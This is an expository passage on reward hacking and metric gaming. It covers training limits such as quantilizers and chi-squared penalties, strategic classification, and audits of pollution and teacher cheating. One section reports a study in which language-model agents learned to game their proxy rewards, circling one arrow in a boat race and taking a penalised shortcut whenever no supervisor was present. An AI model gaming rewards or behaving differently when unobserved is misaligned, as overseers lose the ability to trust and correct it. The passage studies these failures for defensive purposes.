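This leads to a simple test. Training should stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < S × sin θ,

where S is the gain per unit of distance when moving straight uphill. If θ is 30°, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. If θ is 60°, it stops at 87% of that rate.

Up to that point, no step lowers any target within θ of the proxy. In the researchers' simulations, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the available reward on average, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. The rule stops as soon as one possible target might fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise.

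Overestimating θ only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it may produce a policy as bad as one trained without a limit. The rule also requires the policy's action frequencies, which are easy to calculate in a small grid but take a lot of computation to estimate for a large model.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the reference policy's highest-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one. With a top-10% rule, a developer could draw 1,000 answers, rank them by proxy score and pick one of the top 100 at random.

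The guarantee comes from how much the rule can change each answer's probability. Answers in the top tenth become ten times as likely, and all the others become impossible. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

quantilizer's average cost ≤ reference policy's average cost / 0.1.

If the reference policy's answers cause an average of 0.02 points of harm, the quantilizer's answers cause an average of at most 0.2. If one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers would be disastrous, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's will be, even if the proxy gives every disastrous answer its highest score. These limits hold even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is or how accurate the proxy is.

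Best-of-10 has the same limit, because the chance that an answer appears among ten draws is at most ten times its original probability. For best-of-64, the multiplier is 64. If an agent applies the rule to each action separately, the limit grows tenfold with each action, so a sequence of three actions could be 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. The agent would have to apply the rule to whole plans to keep the multiplier at ten.

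The bound limits harm but does not guarantee improvement. A quantilizer can still choose an answer that is worse than the reference policy's average if the proxy ranks that answer in the top tenth.

### Penalties on the situations a policy reaches

An ordinary KL penalty compares two policies' choices in the same situation, but small differences in those choices can add up when an agent acts many times. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy counts the cost of the insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less than the reference policy looks similar at each step, but its patients' blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

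Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to how often the policy takes each action in each situation. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence. If m is the share of the time that the new policy takes a particular action in a particular situation, and m₀ is the reference policy's share, then

χ² = Σ m²/m₀ − 1.

χ² divergence is much more sensitive than KL to behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. If the policy starts doing something half the time that the reference policy did 1% of the time, KL is 1.6 and χ² is about 24. If the reference policy did it only 0.01% of the time, KL rises to 3.9 and χ² to about 2,500. In the heavy-tail example, where KL almost vanished, χ² is about 100 at both thresholds.

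The guarantee depends on the correlation r between the proxy and the target under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in units of their standard deviation under that policy, and let g be the increase in the proxy. Then

target gain ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

This suggests maximising the average proxy score minus λ√χ², where χ² measures how far the new policy diverges from the reference policy, λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), and r is the proxy's correlation with the true objective. The higher the correlation, the smaller the penalty needed. The guarantee applies only if the reference policy could also do everything the new policy does.

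The table shows the median target score from five training runs in each simulation. Higher scores are better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. In the chatbot simulation, which has only one step, the two kinds of penalty differ only in whether they use KL or χ².

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy without a limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the target |
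|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a limit, the traffic policy learned to stop cars on the slip roads, which raised average speed on the motorway but left the stopped drivers waiting indefinitely. Both penalties prevented this. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, the KL penalty on actions gave little or no improvement over the reference policy, while the χ² penalty gave a large improvement for glucose and a small one for the pandemic. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties is too small to show that χ² is better.

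Even the successful penalty achieved less improvement than training on the target: 86% as much in the glucose simulation and only 11% as much in the pandemic simulation. These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on the target, which a real developer could not observe.

### Preparing for the worst possible target

Many different targets could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these would be worst for it. This is a max-min method, since it maximises a minimum. In the same units as before, it guarantees that

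target gain ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The formula follows from splitting the target into two parts. The first is r times the proxy, so it contributes rg. The second is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). Changing the policy by χ² can move the average of any reward by at most √χ² standard deviations. If the proxy rises by g, the average of the second part can move by at most √(χ² − g²) of its standard deviations. In the worst case, it falls by that full amount.

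The table gives the guaranteed gain when the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation.

| Correlation r | χ² divergence | Guaranteed target gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.87 × 1 = −0.37 |

A negative figure means that the target could fall without violating the guarantee, not that it will. With a correlation of 0.8, the policy can raise the proxy by the same amount and lose the guarantee only because it moved further. With a correlation of 0.5, it has already lost the guarantee at a divergence of 2.

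The max-min bound is slightly tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues', which gives 0.19 instead of 0.2 in the first row. But whenever the proxy has risen, the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, when

χ² < g²/(1 − r²).

For a gain of 1, this limit is 2.8 if the correlation is 0.8 and 1.3 if it is 0.5. The max-min method therefore improves the estimate of the worst case without widening the range of policies that are certain to help.

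The same condition is demanding for best-of-n, for which χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) if no scores are tied. If the proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed, best-of-10 raises the proxy by 1.54 standard deviations with a χ² of 4.3, so a guaranteed improvement requires a correlation above 0.67. Under the same assumption, best-of-64 raises the proxy by 2.34 standard deviations with a χ² of 31, which requires a correlation above 0.91.

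Both methods have to estimate χ², which they do with a second network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method trained this network too little, so policies still reached situations that the reference policy never had. A correlation measured under the reference policy doesn't limit how bad the target can be in those situations. Training the network for longer made policies reach them less often.

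Liu and colleagues report better worst-case scores than the earlier method in their tests, but results on the actual target were mixed. The max-min policy did better on the target in the pandemic and glucose simulations, while the earlier method did better in the traffic, tomato and chatbot simulations. The reference policy's worst-case score is zero by definition, and the max-min policies that Liu and colleagues selected scored from −1.4 to −268 in the four simulations other than the chatbot. Those policies still improved on the reference policy's actual target scores, though the theorem had not guaranteed that they would.

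The method can also be made more specific if the developer knows that the target is a weighted sum of certain features, such as commuting time and acceleration. It then only has to consider different weights. This specific version achieved a better target score in the pandemic simulation than the general one (−9.90 compared with −11.01), and its worst-case weights show which features the policy might neglect. The protection weakens if the developer's list leaves out a feature that matters.

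### Discounting unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' method for best-of-n gives each answer its own penalty. Like taking the minimum score from an ensemble, it is pessimistic about uncertain answers, but it uses only one reward model. The adjusted score is

proxy score − λ × unfamiliarity.

To measure unfamiliarity, the developer collects ordinary answers from the policy and trains a small network to predict the numbers that the reward model computes internally when processing them. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so its squared prediction error serves as the penalty. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 1, one answer scores 3 with a squared error of 2, and another scores 2 with a squared error of 0.5. The adjusted scores are 1 and 1.5, so the second answer ranks higher. Collecting the training answers requires prompts but no human labels.

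The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n and at n = 512. The network was trained only on GSM8K answers.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

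The penalty reduced the fall in accuracy on all three sets. But on the two that the network was not trained on, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing a weak reward model with a preference for typical answers. That preference would help less where typical answers are wrong, and it could reject a correct but unusual solution.

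Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting where the true reward is linear, their method beats ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows with √(ln n). As n grows, the method's shortfall from the best available answer becomes a negligible share of that answer's reward. The proof needs strong assumptions about the reward model and the network, so it does not guarantee the results for language models.

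### Choosing the reference policy and the limit

Most of these methods depend on a good reference policy. If the reference policy invents a source in 5% of its answers, a top-10% rule could let that rise to 50%. The same tenfold limit applies to improvements, so if the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the rule can raise its success rate to at most 1%, even with a perfect proxy. A strict limit therefore restricts improvement most where the reference policy is weak, which may be where the developer most wants training to help.

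The correlation also has to be estimated. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the target on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval. If 100 independent trusted checks gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86 under the usual assumptions. Using the lower end would reduce the guaranteed gain in the first row of the max-min table from 0.2 to about 0.02.

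Training can be very sensitive to the correlation setting. In the tomato simulation, where the reference policy scored 5.96, the max-min policy scored 8.24 when Liu and colleagues set the correlation to 0.4, but 0.16 when they set it to 0.7. Very low settings should produce cautious policies, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations they produced policies much worse than the reference policy. Keeping the reference policy would have avoided that loss, so training must have fallen well short of the best policy by its own formula. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value when nothing better is known.

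### When changing the learner does not help

Fixing some proxy failures requires a different proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of small grid worlds. The models could see a proxy reward, while the researchers recorded a hidden target reward. Before training, the models did badly on both. Training raised the proxy reward much more than the target reward.

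In a boat race, the agent was supposed to complete laps but earned points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, their visible reward reached about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero. In another environment, the agent lost points for taking a dangerous shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present. The models learned to take the shortcut, and at 14 billion parameters the visible reward reached about 40 and the hidden reward about 25.

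The researchers tried several changes to how the models learned. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts led to the same behaviour in the shortcut world. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed it, and showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two did not prevent it. A small bonus for varied actions did not fix the failures, and a larger one made the models incoherent. All the runs used the same small KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger one would have helped. A penalty strong enough to keep the models close to their original behaviour would also have kept them bad at the tasks.

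Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found. In the boat race, the reward seems to have contributed too. A much larger model completed laps without any training on the task, but its visible reward was about 24, barely more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. Training would therefore have favoured laps only slightly, even if the models had explored both strategies.

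## Weighting measures that people can manipulate

Unlike a developer, who can penalise a policy for moving away from its reference policy, a bank can only choose how it scores its customers and how much depends on the score. People who learn the scoring rule will change their behaviour to suit it, and they gain more from changing a measure that has a larger weight.

### Measured and unmeasured work

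In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Economists already argued against large bonuses because a noisy measure makes a worker's pay depend on luck. The multitask model adds the argument that a bonus for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work.

Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The school asks for 20 hours on exam material and 20 on things the exam doesn't test, such as curiosity, and the teacher agrees. The school then adds a bonus for exam scores. However small the bonus, the teacher is now better off spending all 40 hours on exam material. If the school needs some of both kinds of teaching, a flat salary is better than any exam bonus.

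Usually the two kinds of work compete less directly. Suppose a bonus adds an hour of exam teaching and removes half an hour of other teaching. Leaving aside what the bonus costs, the school benefits only if an hour of other teaching is worth less than twice as much as an hour of exam teaching. A weak bonus can therefore be the better choice even when the exam has no random error, if what the exam omits is valuable and teachers can easily shift their effort.

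The argument assumes that people do some unmeasured work without a bonus, perhaps because they enjoy it or think it is right. A worker who responds only to bonuses would do little on a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom also point out that an employer can divide the work so that one worker does the easily measured tasks for a large bonus and another does the rest on a salary.

In 2026, Wang and Huang extended the multitask model to the evaluation of AI systems. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment fits the same pattern, since the policy got better at what the rubrics rewarded and worse at what they mostly left out.

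### Putting less weight on manipulable data

A lender has a different problem from the school's, because it wants to learn something about its applicants rather than to direct their effort. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who sees a score that people can raise by gaming. People differ in the trait that the designer wants to know, η, and in their gaming ability, γ, which covers willingness as well as skill. If the designer puts a weight of w on the score, people respond in proportion to that weight, so in a simple version of the model the score is

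x = η + wγ.

The designer then makes a decision about each person, such as a credit limit, equal to w times the score. The ideal decision would equal η. If η and γ are independent, with averages of zero and variances of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving the trait too little weight. The second is the error from gaming. Gaming is multiplied by w in the score and by w again in the decision, so its variance in the decision is w⁴.

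A naive designer chooses the weight using data from before anyone had a reason to game the score. In those data the score equals the trait, so the designer sets the weight to 1. Once people start gaming, the error is 1.00, which is no better than ignoring the score and treating everyone alike.

The designer can collect new data and refit the weight. When people respond to a weight of w, the weight that best fits their data is 1/(1 + w²). If the weight starts at 1, the first refit lowers it to 0.5. People then game less, so the next refit raises it to 0.8, and the one after that lowers it to 0.61. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, where the error is 0.32, but a weight of 0.59 would give the lowest error, 0.29.

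The table divides the error into the part that would remain if the designer used the scores as well as possible and the part that comes from using them less well.

| Weight | Error that the scores can't remove | Error from using the scores badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (refitted until it settles) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best if the designer can commit) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
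| 0 (score ignored) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the available scores, but a lower weight would make the scores more informative. Cutting the weight by 0.01 reduces the error from uninformative scores by about 0.006 and adds only about 0.0004 to the error from using the scores less well. This differs from shrinking a score to correct for random noise, because here the error in the scores grows with the weight placed on them.

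The designer has to commit to the lower weight because, once people have responded to 0.59, their data will seem to justify 0.74. If people expect the designer to give in, they will game more, and the weight will drift back to 0.68 and settle there. Competition makes commitment harder because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore see the settled weight as the likely outcome in a competitive market and suggest that a government could improve on it.

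Gaming makes the score less informative in this model because people differ in their ability to game. If everyone raised their score by the same amount, the designer could subtract it. Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming does nothing useful, and they count only the accuracy of the decisions, ignoring what people spend on gaming.

Refitting can work much worse than it does in this example. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated a rule based on three behaviours, with settings chosen to show how standard methods can fail. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 when behaviour stayed fixed and 3,961 once people changed their behaviour in response to the rule. Refitting on all the past data reduced the error to 4.4 after three rounds, but it took about 1,000 rounds to reach 1.96. A rule designed from the start to account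 for these responses had an error of 1.94. When the designer refitted on only the latest data, the weight on the behaviour that was easiest to game kept switching between high and low without settling.

To anticipate how people will respond, the designer has to know how hard each behaviour is to change. When the estimates of this difficulty were twice the true values and ignored interactions between behaviours, the error was 10.8. This was far lower than the ordinary regression's error, but slightly higher than the 8.4 that two rounds of refitting would have given.

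### Strategic classification

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and three colleagues described yes-or-no decisions as a game, which they called strategic classification. The designer publishes a rule, and people then change their features if being accepted is worth more to them than the effort or expense of changing. The designer aims to accept the right people after everyone has responded.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose credit score would be at least 600 without any gaming. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $2, so applicants will add up to 50 points. If the bank sets the cutoff at 600, it will accept everyone who started at 550 or above. If it sets the cutoff at 650, only people who started at 600 or above will reach it, so the bank will accept exactly the people it wants. But applicants who started between 600 and 649 now have to spend up to $100 to get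 a loan they already deserved.

The best rule is much harder to find when there are many features and the costs can take any form. As Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight explain in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Hardt and colleagues proved that even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find in general, so no known algorithm can find one efficiently in every case. Hardt and colleagues also gave an efficient method for some types of cost.

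### Causes and correlates

The bank's applicants gained points without becoming more likely to repay. They could instead have gained points by paying off an old debt, which might also have made the next loan safer. Rewarding a cause of the target can lead people to improve the target itself, but a measure that rewards something merely correlated with it is prone to the causal failure described earlier.

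*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions they ask. Pupils may then ask questions that get in the way of learning. Attendance is arguably closer to a cause of learning, since pupils can't learn from a lesson they miss, but Manheim points out that pupils who come only because attendance counts may sleep or disrupt the class.

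The designer needs to consider how people can raise each measure with the least effort. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have studied how to choose weights so that people put their effort into useful activities. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a pupil's exam mark and 2 to the homework mark. An hour spent learning exam tricks adds 3 points to the exam mark alone, and an hour spent copying from friends adds 3 to the homework mark alone. If only the exam counts, exam tricks are the best use of the hour. If the exam and homework count equally, an hour of study raises the final mark by 2 points and either shortcut raises it by 1.5, so study becomes the best choice even though neither measure has improved.

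Some designers avoid gaming by using only features they believe are linked to the target by more than correlation. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats the chosen features as impossible to manipulate and all the others as free to manipulate, whereas people can change most behaviours with some effort. A feature that is only correlated with the target can still be informative if it is hard to fake. Their own model assumes that changing a behaviour never changes the target, so it would not cover a pupil who raises an exam score by studying.

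### When gaming costs differ between people

The cutoff of 650 worked because an extra point cost every applicant the same amount. Suppose instead it costs some applicants $1 and others $4. The first group will add up to 100 points and pass if they started at 550 or above, while the second will add at most 25 and pass only if they started at 625 or above. The bank now lends to some people it should reject and turns away others it should accept. If gaming is easier for people with more money, education or free time, the rule favours those who already have advantages. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan developed this objection in 2019.

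One response is to set a separate cutoff for each group. In the example, a cutoff of 700 for the first group and 625 for the second would select exactly the right people. But a bank rarely knows how much gaming costs each applicant, and the law may forbid it from treating groups differently. Another response is to subsidise the group that faces higher costs of gaming. Hu and colleagues found cases in which such a subsidy helped the designer but left both groups worse off.

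A designer can also put less weight on the features that some people can game much more easily than others, which reduces those people's advantage without classifying anyone. The 2020 paper's method also lets the designer count what people spend on gaming as a loss. A company that cares only about its profits has little reason to do this, as Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge, so a regulator might have to require it.

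A rule can sometimes be more accurate when meeting it is a greater burden for some people than for others. If a welfare programme asks applicants to queue, and people with low incomes lose less by queueing, willingness to queue is evidence of need. This helps the programme identify people in need, but it takes up their time and may exclude those too ill to queue.

### A field experiment in Kenya

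In an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule that anticipates gaming. Lenders in Kenya often set credit limits based on how people use their phones, and by one estimate 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. The researchers built an app that recorded similar data, such as the number of calls and texts but not their content. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people cash based on its predictions of their income, intelligence test score or overall phone activity. Participants had reported their income and taken the test when they enrolled.

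The researchers first estimated how hard it was for people to change their behaviour. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could observe how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered each participant a payment for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent. People gaming a real lending rule may learn better methods over time, so the researchers held focus groups to find the most effective methods and discussed with every participant how to change different behaviours.

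They assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square:

cost = ½ × c × change².

A person who earns b for each unit of a behaviour will then change it by b/c. The estimated value of c, in US cents, was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.591 for calls made. At one cent per action, a typical participant would therefore send about 29 more texts a week but make only 1.7 more calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th. Advanced technical skills accounted for little of this difference, since they made gaming only about 10% easier.

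The standard rule came from LASSO, a type of regression that drops the less useful predictors, and minimised the error on ordinary behaviour. The adjusted rule minimised the error on the behaviour that the researchers expected once people had responded. With a single behaviour, this means choosing the weight w to minimise the average of

[target − constant − w × (ordinary behaviour + w/c)]².

w/c is the expected response, so a rule scores worse if it puts a large weight on a behaviour that is easy to change. The researchers let c vary between people when they calculated the weights, but applied the same rule to everyone. They limited each rule to three behaviours to make it easy to understand. The table shows the two rules for income, in cents per action.

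| Behaviour | Gaming cost (c) | Standard weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The standard weight on texts sent gives a typical person an incentive to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the adjusted weight reduces that to three. The weight on calls changed little because calls are hard to manipulate. The two rules were almost equally accurate on ordinary behaviour.

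In the final stage, participants read in the app that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, it predicted that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the target, the rule, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it also had a calculator that showed how different behaviour would change their payment. Nobody who had seen a rule for a target later received a hidden rule for that target. The table shows the root mean square error in dollars, when the average payment was about $3.

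| Target | Standard, hidden | Adjusted, hidden | Standard, disclosed | Adjusted, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.24 | 3.23 | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| Intelligence | 5.15 | 5.17 | 5.32 | 5.14 |
| Phone activity | 3.66 | 2.97 | 5.76 | 4.01 |
| All three | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Across all three targets, the adjusted rule's error was 5% lower than the standard rule's when the rules were hidden and 13% lower when they were disclosed. Most of the gain came from phone activity, where adjustment reduced the error after disclosure by $1.75, compared with about $0.20 for each of the other targets. Phone use explained 76% of the variation in phone activity but only about 2% in income or intelligence, so the standard rules for those two targets had little accuracy to lose.

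The 2020 results were also imprecise. The disclosed rules were tested on only 252 weeks of individual behaviour for the standard version and 216 for the adjusted one. Their combined errors differed by $0.62, which could be due to chance, since the standard errors were $0.51 and $0.41. Björkegren and colleagues report more precise estimates in the 2025 version of the paper. They found that disclosure worsened the standard rule's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the adjusted rule's by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points).

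The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. In 2020 the researchers reported an 8% increase in error from disclosure with the adjusted rule, because they compared the disclosed adjusted rule with the hidden standard rule. The adjusted rule's error was 13% higher when disclosed than when hidden. The first comparison is more useful to a lender that now keeps a standard rule secret and is deciding whether to publish an adjusted one.

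The model correctly predicted that adjustment would help, but the errors it predicted after disclosure, $4.34 for the standard rule and $3.85 for the adjusted one, were too low. Participants' responses were noisy. Those who were asked to act like high earners without seeing the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule tended to move in the right direction, but neither response was clearly different from zero.

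The researchers extended the final stage of the study because a server ran out of storage and a power cut disrupted data collection. They also amended the registered plan during the study, but before analysing the main results, to make squared error the main measure of performance.

Few organisations could pay people for months to find out how they would game a rule, so the researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these predictions correlated with the measured costs at 0.75 but were generally too low.

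The online appendix to the latest version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), describes rules built from another survey, which used hypothetical questions. The cost of manipulating texts sent, as estimated from the answers, was about 100 times the measured cost. Even so, the researchers' model predicts that the survey-based income rule would have an error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The model predicts no improvement from the survey-based rule for intelligence. The researchers have not tested either rule on people, and their model's predictions about disclosure in the experiment were too optimistic.

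## Audits, secrecy and changing tests

In the Nairobi experiment, an app recorded people's phone use directly, so they could change their scores only by changing what they did. Many organisations instead rely on reports from the party they are measuring, or from someone that party pays. A factory can then lower its recorded pollution without reducing its emissions, and adjusting the weights does not help when the numbers are false. Similarly, a school that knows the questions on an exam can rehearse the answers, which takes less work than teaching the subject. An organisation can respond by checking reports, taking over the measurement, or making the measure harder to predict.

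### How often to audit

Suppose that cheating gains someone G, that an auditor detects it with probability p, and that the penalty is F. A person who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk will stay honest if

p × F > G.

If a false report saves a factory $100 and the fine is $2,000, the regulator must detect just over 5% of false reports to make them unprofitable, because the detection rate has to exceed the saving divided by the fine. Audits cost more than fines do, so in theory the cheapest policy is an enormous fine and very few audits. In practice, the law usually caps the fine, and a small firm can't pay more than it has. With a cap of $500, the regulator must detect more than 20% of false reports, and if its auditors recognise only half of the false reports they examine, it must audit more than 40% of reports. With a cap below $100, even auditing every report would not be enough.

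Repeated cheating is harder to deter when there is only one penalty to impose, such as dismissal. Suppose an inspector files ten reports, each with a 25% chance of an audit that would expose a fake, and losing the job would cost the inspector $500. Faking one report gains $100 but costs $125 on average, so it isn't worth it. Faking all ten gains $1,000 and makes dismissal 94% likely, but the average cost is only $472. An audit rate that deters faking one report can therefore leave faking many profitable. A separate $500 fine for each fake that auditors find would make faking all ten unprofitable, since the average cost would rise to $1,250.

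The calculation also assumes that nobody knows which reports the auditors will check, and that the auditors are honest.

### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Because the plants chose and paid the auditors, a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

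Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years by randomly applying it to about half of 473 plants and leaving the rest under the old rules. They assigned each of these treated plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

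Near the end, the colleges back-checked some plants that were audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants as just within the limit for airborne particles (between 75% and 100% of it) and only 7% as above it. The back-checks found 19% just within the limit and 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

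Plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an accurate report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the estimated difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

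Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the bonus alone would not have made honesty profitable. The researchers estimate that travelling to a plant and taking real readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit, while the best and worst rates of pay differed by only 17,500. Auditors probably also feared losing future work. Higher pay raises F by giving an auditor more to lose, but this has no effect if p is zero. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

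The auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could make sure its filters were running that day. Two years was also too short to show whether auditors would eventually start bribing the back-checkers. The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

### Automated monitors

If an instrument sends its readings straight to the regulator, there is no intermediate report to falsify. China adopted this approach for air pollution. For years before that, local environmental bureaus had collected and submitted the readings without outside checks, while local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting government targets. Under the new system, stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and software flagged those whose readings differed from nearby stations'. A daily average for coarse particles (PM10) also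 required 20 hours of data instead of 12, which left less room to omit the most polluted hours.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city connected its monitors to a new network. The connection itself would not change air quality, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that the earlier figures were too low. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. The instruments for measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. The jump was statistically clear in 33 of the 74 cities for which it was estimated separately. Poorer and more polluted cities had tended to under-report more.

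Officials still tampered with the air around the automated instruments. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore transferred the stations from the cities to six private companies, which it chose by tender and paid itself. As in Gujarat, those being measured could no longer choose their monitors or pay them directly.

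Cities found another way to pay the companies that ran their monitors, by awarding them other environmental contracts. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined such contracts with these six companies. After the reform, the chance that a city gave a contract in any quarter to the company running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five companies, from a base rate of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite estimates did not change. Local officials also took less action over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories further away.

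By a rough calculation, these arrangements cancelled 65–130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that made them. The cities chose when to award contracts, and more polluted cities awarded them more often, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. However, the satellite data make it unlikely that the air really became cleaner. The government could have barred each company from other business with the cities it monitored, though Fisman and colleagues speculate that fewer companies would then have bid.

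### Catching teachers who alter answers

When repeating every measurement is too expensive, statistical analysis can suggest which ones to check. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) used it to look for teacher cheating in test results from Chicago's public elementary schools between 1993 and 2000. When a teacher fills in or corrects pupils' answers, the class's scores tend to rise sharply and then fall back the next year. Many pupils also tend to give the same block of answers, sometimes getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

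Either trace could have an innocent cause, such as an excellent teacher or a class that studied the same topic unusually well. But without cheating, strange answer patterns should be no more common in classrooms where scores rise and then fall than in other classrooms. Jacob and Levitt used the excess of classrooms with both traces to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true figure may be higher, since the method can't detect a teacher who allows extra time.

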